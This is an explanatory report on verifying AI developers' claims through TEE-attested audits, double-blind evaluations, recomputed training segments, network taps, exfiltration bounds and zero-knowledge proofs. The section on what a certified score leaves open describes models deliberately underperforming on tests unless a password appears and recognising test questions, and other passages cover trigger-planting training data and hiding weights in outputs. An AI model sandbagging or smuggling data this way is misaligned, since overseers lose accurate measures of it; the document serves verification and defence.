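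Under these constraints, a program could not simply copy finished weights out of the data. The developer would have to hide the trick in f or L, where human inspectors or an AI model that reads code could focus their search. This makes cheating harder but doesn't prove that the code contains no tricks. Baker and colleagues also suggest storing programs securely so that verifiers can re-examine them when better methods exist, which might deter a developer whose violation would take years.

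The training data also need checking, because malicious examples can train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a trial with a non-public training set hosted by the research group EleutherAI. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, used its PySyft library to show that outsiders can run their own safety tests on such data without the owner revealing the data.

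### From a test score to a customer's answer

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for the testing and use of a model. It involves a model provider, an auditor who writes the test, a regulator who agrees the test code and questions with the auditor, and the users. The provider doesn't share its weights, and the auditor shows the test only to the regulator. The system has three stages:

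1. **Preparation (optional).** The provider sends its encrypted model to a TEE, which rounds the weights to fewer bits. The TEE returns the smaller model in encrypted form and publishes a certificate linking the two models' hashes.
2. **Audit.** The provider and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE, then send it the encrypted model and the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps the test and model code from interfering with the measurements. It releases a single overall score and publishes a certificate in a public log.
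3. **Use.** Another TEE downloads the certificates and loads the provider's model. If the model's hash does not match, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, a user can send an encrypted prompt and receive an answer with a certificate that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

The signature on the audit certificate has to cover the score as well as the hashes, or someone could attach a false score to a genuine test. The paper's description includes the score in the signed data, but its pseudocode signs only the hashes.

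In the running example, a customer who receives instructions for making a biological weapon could take the certified answer to the regulator. The developer could not claim that another model had written it, and the regulator would have evidence that the test had missed something.

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE that doesn't support GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice questions, XSum for summaries and ToxicChat for harmful replies. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on an ordinary CPU and a 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

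| | Enclave, 4 CPU cores | Ordinary machine, 4 CPU cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

(A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

The enclave cut the speed by only about a tenth, but it required renting a larger machine, which more than doubled the price. Most of the remaining gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure is for the ordinary CPU machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect that confidential GPUs could reduce the overhead to about 5 times. They did not build such a version, but the H100 results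 of Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that certification itself would add much less than that.

The preparation stage creates a more serious problem for safety tests, because it lets the provider test the rounded model and serve the full one on the assumption that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the rounded model scored about seven points lower on MMLU than the 16-bit version, partly because it also had a shorter context (the amount of text it can take in at once). If rounding also reduces a model's knowledge of biological weapons, the rounded model could pass the test while customers use a full model that would fail, and every certificate would still be valid. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the developer to test the version it serves.

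All parties also have to trust Amazon as the hardware vendor. They could repeat the audit on hardware from several vendors so that each party gets a certificate it accepts. But this would put the weights and the questions at greater risk, because a flaw in any one of the systems could expose them. The certificates also don't stop a user from extracting information about the model through its answers.

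### Testing with questions the developer cannot see

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that it is hard to trust evaluators' independence or results unless they have enough privacy. If an evaluator sends its questions through the developer's normal API, the developer receives them in readable form and could train on them, even by accident.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early attempt to keep both the model and the test questions secret. In 2024, OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) ran a trial in a TEE on Microsoft's cloud, using an AMD processor and an H100. GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret questions. A researcher wrote the test code using mock versions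 of both. Anthropic and the institute then reviewed and signed the code before the real files entered the TEE.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on what to run took far longer. The trial also left the model's design visible to the researcher. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that, because both the model and the data were already public, the trial didn't show whether organisations would trust the method with anything secret.

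In 2026, Google DeepMind announced tests of a proprietary Gemini model against confidential questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI Safety Institute both tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in a TEE with an H100 on Google Cloud. AVERI used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and the Singapore institute used its own prompts about harmful content in the local context.

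The organisations also needed a way to handle secret code, since the program that runs a model can reveal how the model works. In the scheme that Trask and colleagues describe, each side shows most of its code and redacts the sensitive parts. The system then checks that the redacted parts call only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out, so the evaluator can be fairly confident that hidden code will not leak the evaluator's questions. The list gives less assurance that the score is honest, because the developer might still use permitted functions to make the model answer test questions differently.

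The security of the scheme also depends on the cloud provider and the hardware maker not colluding. In these pilots, Google was both the cloud provider and the owner of the model under test, so the evaluators relied on the chips to keep their questions secret from Google. The pilots covered the testing stage. The procedure ends when the evaluator has the score and the TEE shuts down, so a customer would need another certificate to know that an answer came from the tested weights.

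### What a certified score leaves open

Even a complete chain of certificates can't show that the test measures the danger it is meant to measure. But if the parties agree on open-source test code in advance, outside experts can look for mistakes in the scoring, and the certificate shows that the developer ran the version they examined.

The model may also underperform on the test on purpose, as research cited by Schnabl and colleagues shows language models can. A developer could train a model to give wrong answers to questions about biological weapons unless the prompt contains a password. The model's hash would be the same whether or not the prompt contained the password, so the chain would remain valid. A training certificate gives the regulator a fixed set of data and code to search for signs of such training, but the search may miss them.

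Because the developer has committed to the weights, a regulator can retest the same model, which can help reveal deliberate underperformance. If researchers develop a better test a year later, the regulator can ask for the weights and check their hash. It could also fine-tune a copy inside a TEE, which might bring out knowledge that the model had withheld. Or it could send test questions as an ordinary customer and use the answer certificates to confirm that the answers come from the tested model. This makes it harder for a model to recognise a test by its setting, but one that recognises the questions themselves could still underperform every time.

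Secrecy creates a different problem for an honest developer. If its model fails, the developer cannot see whether the questions were ambiguous, the marking was wrong, or the auditor chose questions to make the model fail. A rival state would have particular reason to suspect the auditor of this. Keeping only the questions secret reduces the opportunity for abuse. The developer can then inspect the scoring program and the software around it, and a commitment to the questions lets it check that other developers faced the same ones. The auditor could later publish retired questions, and anyone could compare them with the commitment. Until then, someone the developer trusts has to review the questions. In *Attestable Audits* the regulator does this, but two rival states may not be able to agree on a reviewer.

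A developer can also test repeatedly and report only the best result. Trask and colleagues give the example of an AI company that tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published the top scorer. A certificate for the winning version would be genuine but would not reveal the other 26. Logging every attempt publicly would help, provided the developer cannot keep certificates out of the log. Baker and colleagues suggest that chips securely store a count of the certificates they have issued, so a verifier would notice if the developer handed over too few.

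## Can committed records be checked by re-running part of the work?

Workload certificates require a TEE to run or monitor the whole computation. With recomputation, the developer can train on ordinary chips. The developer commits to a detailed record during training, and the verifier later has randomly chosen parts of the training re-run on separate machines.

Those machines form the trusted cluster, which both sides have vetted. The two sides therefore have to agree on only a small number of machines instead of every chip in a data centre. The cluster has to read the developer's weights and data, but it reports only a match or a mismatch.

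### From a training transcript to a verdict

Shavit proposed checking AI training in this way in 2023. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the code, the settings, the order of the data and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals. Later that year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud introduced the name "Proof-of-Training-Data" for any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights.

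Suppose the developer in the running example saves a checkpoint every 100 training steps. Two neighbouring checkpoints, with the data and code for the steps between them, make up a segment. The check then works as follows:

1. During training, the developer hashes each checkpoint, each batch of data, the code, the settings and the random seeds, and sends the hashes to the regulator.
2. Once it has the hashes, the regulator picks some segments at random.
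3. The developer loads the records for those segments onto the trusted cluster, which checks them against the hashes.
4. The cluster starts from the first checkpoint of a segment, repeats the 100 steps and compares the resulting weights with the second checkpoint.
5. The cluster tells the regulator whether they match.

The regulator must choose only after the developer has committed. Otherwise, the developer could record those segments honestly and invent the rest.

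Each checkpoint ends one segment and begins the next, so the segments form a chain. If the chain starts from weights that the regulator knows to be random, and every segment reproduces, then the recorded training leads to the final weights. A developer who submits weights that the recorded training didn't produce must therefore include at least one false segment. The regulator could find it by re-running every segment, but that would take about as much computation as the original training.

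A transcript still covers only the work that the developer chose to record. To connect the transcript to what the chips ran, Shavit proposed having each chip's firmware occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it holds. An inspector could retrieve the snapshots later, and the developer would have to produce a transcript of training that leads to those weights. More recent proposals collect the evidence from network cables, so they don't rely on the chips' firmware.

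### How many segments does the regulator have to check?

Suppose a fraction f of the segments is false. A randomly chosen segment is honest with probability 1 − f, so k independent choices all miss the false segments with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

```
P(detect) = 1 − (1 − f)^k
```

Setting this to 95% and solving for k gives k = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), which is roughly 3/f when f is small.

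| Share of segments that is false | Checks needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula doesn't depend on the total number of segments, so about 300 checks will usually expose a developer who falsified 1% of a record, whether the record has ten thousand segments or ten billion. This makes sampling attractive for large data centres. The formula assumes that the regulator might pick the same segment twice. If it never does, its chances of detecting the falsification are slightly better.

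However, even a small share of false answers can be a large number. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answering about 17 billion requests a day. If 3,000 randomly chosen answers all match when re-run, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the answers are false, but that could still be 17 million a day. This check may be good enough for a rule about the main use of the fleet, but not for a rule that forbids even a few answers about biological weapons.

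The formula is also misleading when a large violation needs only a few false segments. In the running example, the developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations but wants to report 8 × 10^24. It could record the start and end of the run honestly, leave out the middle, and join the two parts with a single segment in which the weights jump. If the record has 10,000 segments, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of including the false one. For a 95% chance, the regulator would need to check 9,500 segments.

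A better approach is to look for suspicious segments before choosing which to re-run. The cluster can measure how far the weights moved between every pair of checkpoints without repeating any training, and a jump that replaces most of a training run should stand out. The developer could make the jump less obvious by spreading it over many segments, but this would increase f and make random checks more effective. Choi and colleagues proposed another test, based on the fact that models tend to fit data unusually well for a while after training on it. If a checkpoint doesn't show this effect on the data the developer claims to have just used, the record is suspect.

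Some false records will pass however many segments the regulator checks, because they reproduce correctly. Baker and colleagues describe several ways for a developer to exaggerate how much computation it did:

- It claims to have run the same job more times than it did.
- It submits code containing calculations that have no effect on the result, and skips them when running the job.
- It declares an AI service whose answers it can predict with less computation than the model would need.

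In each case the trusted cluster reproduces the recorded output, but the developer's chips had time left for other work. Baker and colleagues think the unused calculations would be the hardest to deal with. These tricks matter most when the regulator uses the record for compute accounting, because the exaggerated jobs could hide an undeclared one.

### Checking small blocks inside a TEE

Re-running even one segment of a large model normally requires a machine that can hold the whole model. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this requirement by dividing the work into smaller pieces. Its system, AFTUNE, is meant for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune or run a model whose weights they aren't allowed to see. The customer supplies the training data and wants to know that the company used it as agreed.

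Each layer of a neural network takes in numbers from the layer before and passes its results, called activations, to the next. During training, gradients pass through the layers in the opposite direction. AFTUNE divides this work into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few training steps (for example, layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24).

The company records only the values that enter or leave a block. These include the activations and gradients entering and leaving its layers at each step, and the weights and optimizer state (running averages that some training methods keep between steps) at the start and end of the block. A TEE can recalculate everything inside the block from these values. The output of one block must match the input of the next, so checking every block checks the whole run.

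The company hashes the edge values during training and sends the hashes to the customer. It hashes many small pieces at once on the GPU, because hashing such large arrays one piece at a time would delay training. When the customer later picks a block, a TEE on an ordinary CPU loads the stored values and confirms that they match the hashes. It then repeats the block's calculation and compares the results. The company's GPUs don't need to support confidential computing.

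Jin and colleagues tested the system on two language models and two image models. The table gives their results for 2,048 training examples with medium-sized blocks.

| Model | Training time without records | Training time with records | Data stored | TEE time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B (language) | 114.1 s | 135.6 s (+19%) | 213.5 GB | 58.0 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 62.8 s | 76.1 s (+21%) | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
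| DINOv2-Giant (images) | 24.1 s | 34.8 s (+44%) | 19.1 GB | 25.6 s |
| ViT-Large (images) | 6.8 s | 8.9 s (+31%) | 2.9 GB | 15.3 s |

Only ViT-Large was small enough to train entirely inside the TEE for comparison, which took 210.7 seconds, or 31 times as long as normal. Larger blocks reduce the recording overhead but make each check slower. For Llama, the smallest blocks had an overhead of 36% and took 21 seconds to check, while the largest had an overhead of 18% and took 76.2 seconds.

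Checking is quick only because the customer checks few blocks. The Llama run had 128 steps and the model has 32 layers, so the run divides into 128 blocks of four layers and eight steps each. Checking them all would take about 1.7 hours of TEE time for a run that lasted 76 seconds, although several TEEs could share the work.

The company also has to store the edge values until the customer chooses a block. It can instead keep only the hashes and repeat the entire training run after the customer chooses. That doubles the computation needed for training, and the second run must give exactly the same numbers as the first.

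Recording a finished model's answers added less delay. For Qwen, responses took 8% to 14% longer, depending on block size. For Llama, the reported times work out to increases of 4% to 14%, but the percentages printed beside them range from 13% to 19%. Each request to either model required about 1 to 6 MB of storage, and the TEE took 6 to 15 seconds to check a block.

Jin and colleagues calculate how often AFTUNE would detect cheating, using the same kind of sampling formula as above. If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false and the customer checks ten, the chance of detection is about 65%. They point out that customers can improve their chances by choosing blocks to suit the threat. For example, a customer who wants to know whether the company altered the training data can check the block that receives the data at each step. Jin and colleagues don't report testing AFTUNE on deliberately falsified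 blocks.

### Why an honest re-run can give different numbers

The comparison inside the TEE allows for small differences because two honest runs of the same calculation may not agree exactly. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI, the only whole numbers available between 256 and 512 are even. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore has no effect, while adding 2 once does:

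```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

More precise formats have the same problem, but with smaller errors. Each layer of a large model adds up thousands of products, and a GPU splits these sums among many small processors. How it splits them depends on the type of chip, the software, the number of chips sharing the model and the number of requests the GPU handles together (the batch size). If a customer sends the same prompt at a quiet time and again at a busy time, the additions may happen in a different order.

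The difference is usually tiny, but it can grow. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and when two tokens have nearly the same score, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. From then on, the model is continuing a different text. A regulator who only compares the original and re-run answers could accuse an honest developer of using another model.

The regulator could accept any result within a set tolerance of the recorded one, but a dishonest developer could exploit that tolerance. To test how much, Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its prediction. With bfloat16, many of these changes were about as small as the differences between honest runs, so a tolerance wide enough for honest runs would also have accepted them. With float32, a 32-bit format, the differences between honest runs were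 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below even the smallest change that altered a prediction. Jin and colleagues conclude that checks on a model's answers need at least 32-bit precision.

The default setting was bfloat16, and the reported overheads don't appear to include the effect of switching to 32-bit numbers. A 32-bit number takes up twice as much memory as a bfloat16 number, which matters to a company that has chosen 16-bit or smaller formats to save money.

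The training results were more encouraging. Jin and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the weights that would plant a hidden trigger or make the model misclassify a chosen example. Even in bfloat16, the change had to be orders of magnitude larger than the differences between honest runs. But they tested only a single change to the weights, so the result doesn't show whether a developer could carry out the attack through many smaller changes over a long run, each within the tolerance for its block.

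One way to avoid the problem is to make every machine add in the same order. According to Cankaya, a system called Verde does this with 32-bit calculations and gets identical results on several types of NVIDIA GPU. But the developer has to run its model with special GPU programs, which may be slower than the ones it would otherwise choose.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* takes a different approach, which is to record the order that the developer's machines used. It examines two common programs for running language models, vLLM and Hugging Face's transformers library. Their results can change with the size of the batch, but they are the same every time if all the conditions are the same. The main exception is atomic operations, in which processors add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish. If the developer avoids these, a verifier with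 the right information can reproduce the numbers exactly. Cankaya lists what the developer has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the number format that the developer used
- how the developer divided the model among its chips
- the versions of all the software
- the batch size at each step

Only the batch size, a single whole number, changes while the service is running. The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip, because a program on an ordinary CPU can do the additions in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but hasn't optimised the program for speed. How much slower it would be for a large model is still an open engineering question.

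Exact reproduction can also reveal work that the developer left out of its record. Suppose the developer adds an undeclared request to a batch of 31. The GPU may then add numbers in the order it uses for a batch of 32, and re-running only the 31 declared requests would give results that differ from the recorded ones in the last digits. A check that ignored those digits would miss the extra request. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* lists undeclared requests among the attacks that approximate checks make possible, along with unreported changes to the software and messages hidden in the output.

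A verifier that can't reproduce the numbers exactly can still check the output statistically. DiFR, another method that Cankaya describes, gives the verifier's copy of the model the complete text that the developer's model produced. The copy can score all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them, and a disagreement on one token doesn't change the text that follows. A few small disagreements are normal, while a pattern of larger ones suggests another model or weights rounded to fewer bits. The method can detect a substituted model with high confidence, but it is less suited to proving that no information is hidden in the small disagreements.

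### Recording traffic at the cable

In the checks described so far, the developer writes the record. A network tap, a device that copies or measures the traffic on a cable, can provide separate evidence of what the machines did. In Cankaya's overview, the taps sit on the cables between a group of AI servers and everything outside it. For a service that answers customers, the group could be as small as a few hundred chips, because the heaviest traffic stays inside it.

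The tap hashes the passing data and sends only signed hashes to the verifier. It doesn't identify where one file ends and the next begins, because a simpler device offers fewer opportunities for attack. The developer keeps the original data or makes sure it can reproduce them exactly. The developer also writes a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which customer's answer, file transfer or other job. The verifier can check any entry against the hashes, so it doesn't have to trust the manifest.

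The developer needs to know that the verifier's tap isn't leaking secrets. A fibre splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light in two, gives the developer a copy of everything the tap sends. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the tap's. A malicious tap could still hide information in the timing or shape of the light pulses, so the developer retransmits the signal with its own equipment. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

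When the verifier challenges some hashes, the developer puts the original data into a closed evaluation environment inside its own data centre. The environment contains at least three separate computer systems: one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each system checks the data against the hashes, reassembles the files, re-runs the declared work and tests whether it followed the rules. The systems release a result only if they all agree. Cankaya argues that this arrangement removes the need for a chip that both the developer and the verifier trust.

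Re-running a large model requires powerful GPUs, which are hard to inspect, so each party uses a small, simple computer to control them. This computer sends the GPUs the inputs but not the output that the developer claimed, then compares their result with that output. Even if someone has tampered with the GPUs, they can't return the expected answer without doing the calculation.

In the running example, suppose the developer answers a customer with a model that it never tested. The answer passes the tap, and the verifier receives a hash of it. If the verifier later picks that hash, the developer has to name a declared model that produces that exact answer from the customer's prompt.

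Cankaya and colleagues' tap hashes the data and also removes information that someone could hide in the timing of messages or in unused parts of their headers (the labels that direct messages through a network). They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, says the method is meant to show that a cluster did the declared work and nothing else. Someone still has to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

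Training is harder to monitor in this way than answering customers' requests. The chips in a training run constantly exchange gradients and other large arrays, so the verifier can either draw the boundary around the entire cluster or tap the much faster internal connections and record random samples. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared tap technologies for AI data centres and is studying whether passive splitters work reliably at those speeds. Cankaya says the answer will determine whether taps on internal connections can be installed quickly and at a realistic cost.

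The design also assumes that nearly everything leaving the servers can be explained by what went in. This traffic includes file transfers, remote logins and messages that coordinate the machines, as well as answers to customers. Even when the contents are identical, ordinary operating systems may divide them into packets differently each time. The developer would have to store the packets or install networking software that always divides them the same way. Cankaya reports that unpublished work has demonstrated such software on several connected machines, but asks how practical it would be to explain all the traffic.

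### How much information can hide in the outputs?

If some of the output can't be reproduced exactly, the verifier can still limit how much information the unexplained part could carry. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes a way to do this. All traffic passes through a device called a verifier interlock, which commits to it in encrypted form. The verifier occasionally picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation, starting from the recorded inputs, predicts that output well.

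Information theory gives a way to measure how well the permitted computation predicts the tokens that a developer sent. If the computation assigns probability p to a token, that token contains −log2(p) bits of unexplained information. A token with a probability of one half contains one bit, and a token predicted with certainty contains none. Adding up the bits gives an estimate of how much information the developer could have smuggled out, such as the results of a secret job or the weights of a forbidden model.

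Language models make this harder because they usually pick each token at random from the likely ones. If two tokens are equally likely, a dishonest developer can send one bit by choosing between them, and the answer will look normal. The solution is to make the developer commit to the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers. With the same seed, the verifier's copy of the model should pick the same tokens.

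In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) studied how an attacker who controls a company's servers could use the same channel to steal its model's weights, by hiding them in answers to customers. To prevent such theft, Anthropic limits how much data can be uploaded from its systems, but a company can't easily restrict the answers it sells, which the researchers put at around a terabyte of tokens a day. They found that a verifier who knows the seed can greatly reduce how much an attacker could hide, because the choice of tokens is then almost fully determined.

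Even a small tolerance for mismatched tokens can let a developer hide a lot of data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a freely chosen token can carry about 16.6 bits. If the verifier knows the seed but accepts any replacement for up to 1% of tokens, the developer can hide about 0.25 bits per token, or 1.5% of that maximum. For a terabyte of tokens a day, this comes to about 15 GB, which is nearly enough for the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format.

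The verifier can be stricter, because rounding should change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. If one in every 100 tokens has such a near-tie, the developer can hide at most 0.01 bits per token, which reduces the total to about 600 MB a day.

Whether 600 MB is acceptable depends on what the developer wants to hide. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers a ban on further training while companies continue to serve existing models. A developer might secretly use those models to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning and smuggle them out for use elsewhere. The post estimates this would become impractical if recomputation kept the hidden capacity below 0.01%. In the example above, that would be about 100 MB a day, or one free choice between two tokens in every 600 tokens. The post also argues that developers could probably get around milder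 restrictions because existing prototypes leave too much slack. These are one author's estimates, but they suggest that a check good enough to identify a substituted model may be far too loose to enforce a ban on training.

Checking only a sample of outputs increases the amount of data that could escape undetected. A developer could make nearly all its outputs perfectly predictable and fill a few with hidden data. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.01% of outputs are filled this way, the verifier has to check about 30,000 outputs. Information might also escape without passing through the interlock or tap, for instance as radio signals or small variations in power use. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep such channels below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. A steady kilobit per second would carry about 11 MB a day.

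The ICML proposal describes three ways to do the recomputation without exposing the developer's secrets. The developer can re-run the work inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can re-run it inside an enclosure that the developer controls, or the developer can supply a zero-knowledge proof. The proposal also describes possible attacks and a plan for a prototype. Its central claim, that the method can reliably limit unexplained information in a working data centre, has yet to be tested.

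### What happens when a check fails

A check can fail even when the developer is honest. Cankaya's overview distinguishes three kinds of failure. A developer who can't produce data that match a hash fails the challenge outright. If the data match but the re-run gives a different result, the developer may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the computers in the evaluation environment disagree, they release no result and the parties have to investigate.

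Disagreements between the computers also create a small security risk. The verifier's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer to block a result, and each time this could leak one bit of the developer's secrets. The parties therefore need to agree in advance how many disagreements they will tolerate.

Technical faults cause more false alarms as the number of checks grows. Suppose an honest segment fails to reproduce once in 1,000 attempts. With 300 checks, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. With the 30,000 checks needed to detect a violation in 0.01% of segments, the regulator should expect about 30 false alarms and three real detections. Checking more segments helps only if the re-runs are also more reliable, which is another reason to prefer exact reproduction over a loose tolerance.

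Between rival states, even a few unexplained failures could be dangerous. The checks won't deter a state from cheating if it can blame every mismatch on a faulty memory chip, but the agreement may collapse if the verifier treats every fault as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on steps that reveal more and more information until the parties can identify the cause. The overview doesn't work out the details of such an investigation, partly because they are a political question.

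## Can a mathematical proof replace trust in the chip?

With recomputation, the two sides don't have to vet every chip in a data centre, but they still have to agree on the machines that re-run the work. A cryptographic proof removes the need for agreed machines. The developer runs its model on any hardware, then computes a file proving that the committed weights turn a given prompt into a given answer. Anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the file reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the answer reveals.

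Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) cites a time of 803 seconds for zkLLM, a 2024 system, to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens on an A100 GPU, or about 2.6 tokens per second. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026 with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, proves about 110 tokens per second on one H100, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Its test model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

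### From a model to a list of equations

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes three tools that recur in proofs of neural networks: commitments, the sumcheck protocol and lookup tables. All three work with whole numbers, so the developer first has to rewrite the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers.

The numbers are remainders after division by a fixed prime p. Sable, which Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because its remainders fit in a 32-bit word and chips handle them quickly. But using remainders can let errors go undetected. If p were 101, then 60 + 60 would equal 19, and a developer could enter 19 in its record where the model should have produced 120. Sable therefore limits the size of every number so that both sides of each equation stay below p.

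The developer then commits to the weights and to every intermediate value the model computes. For a 4,096-token text and a 32-billion-parameter model, Sable commits to about 117 billion numbers, 34 billion of which are weights. The developer can reuse the commitment to the weights for many proofs, but the intermediate values are new each time.

### A matrix product checked at a random point

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose the developer has committed to A and B and claims that their product is C:

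```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

The regulator could repeat the multiplication, but with real matrices that would be expensive, and it isn't allowed to see A, which might hold the weights. It picks two random numbers instead, say 3 and 5. The first number tells the developer to mix the rows of A in the proportions 1 − 3 = −2 and 3. The second tells it to mix the columns of B in the proportions 1 − 5 = −4 and 5. The same proportions, multiplied together, apply to the entries of C:

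```
rows of A:      −2 × (1, 2) + 3 × (3, 4)          =  (7, 8)
columns of B:   −4 × (5, 7) + 5 × (6, 8)          =  (10, 12)
entries of C:   8 × 19 − 10 × 22 − 12 × 43 + 15 × 50  =  166
```

If C is correct, the last number must equal 7 × 10 + 8 × 12 = 166, and it does. If the developer had changed the 50 in C to 51, the last number would be 181.

In a real model, the lists (7, 8) and (10, 12) would have thousands of entries, and the regulator still shouldn't see them. Sumcheck reduces the long sum to a single multiplication. The developer draws a straight line through each pair of numbers, so that x = 0 gives the first number and x = 1 gives the second. It then sends the regulator the product of the two lines:

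```
a(x) = 7 + x
b(x) = 10 + 2x
g(x) = a(x) × b(x) = 70 + 24x + 2x²
```

The regulator checks that g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166. Then it picks another random number, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 198. The developer has to use its commitments to A and B to show that a(4) = 11 and b(4) = 18. Since 11 × 18 = 198, the check passes.

A developer defending the false total of 181 would have to send a different formula, such as 70 + 39x + 2x², which passes the first check because 70 + 111 = 181. But at x = 4, this formula gives 258. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two values of x, and real systems choose x from an enormous range (about 2^124 values in Sable), so there is almost no chance that the chosen x is one where the false formula matches the true one.

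Each round halves the list, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds. The regulator doesn't have to be present, because the developer can derive each "random" number by hashing everything it has sent so far. The developer can't predict the number before it has fixed its message. This turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

In the last step, the developer had to prove that 11 was the right mix of the entries of A without opening them all, which requires a stronger commitment than a plain Merkle tree. Before hashing a block of numbers, the developer stretches it to twice its length with a Reed–Solomon code, a type of error-correcting code. If two blocks differ in even one number, their stretched versions differ in more than half of their places. A modest number of random openings would therefore almost certainly expose a developer that computed its answer from an altered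 block. Sable makes 153 openings for each column of data. Solberg calculates an error of about 2^−103 for the whole proof, including the effect of a computational puzzle that slows down repeated attempts.

A proof is much better than a sample of re-runs at catching a single error. The random mixes in a sumcheck involve every entry of the matrices, so one false entry changes the result, whereas a sample of re-runs will probably miss one false segment among 10,000.

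Proving a matrix product also takes much less work than computing it. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the work of the sumcheck grows only with the number of entries, about 34 million. Proofs require a lot of computation mainly because of the steps other than the matrix products.

### Lookup tables for the other steps

Between its matrix products, a model also rounds numbers, takes exponentials and applies other nonlinear functions. Equations for these steps would be long, so both sides agree on a table of every valid input with its correct output, and the developer proves that each input-output pair it used appears in the table.

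First the developer turns each pair into a single number by adding the output, multiplied by a random value, to the input. Suppose the table then contains 3 and 7 among its entries, and the model used the first pair twice and the second once. The developer has to show that these two sums are equal:

```
1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7)  =  2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 7)
```

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one term for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times the developer claims to have used it. A false pair with the number 5 would add 1/(Z − 5) to the left, and no term on the right could match it. The check uses a random value of Z, and a version of sumcheck adds up the fractions.

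Using remainders causes a problem here too. If a developer used the same false pair exactly p times, its terms would add up to p/(Z − 5), which is zero modulo p, so the check would miss all of them. A 4,096-token proof in Sable involves 108 billion lookups, far more than p, so Sable divides them into 103 groups, each with fewer than p lookups.

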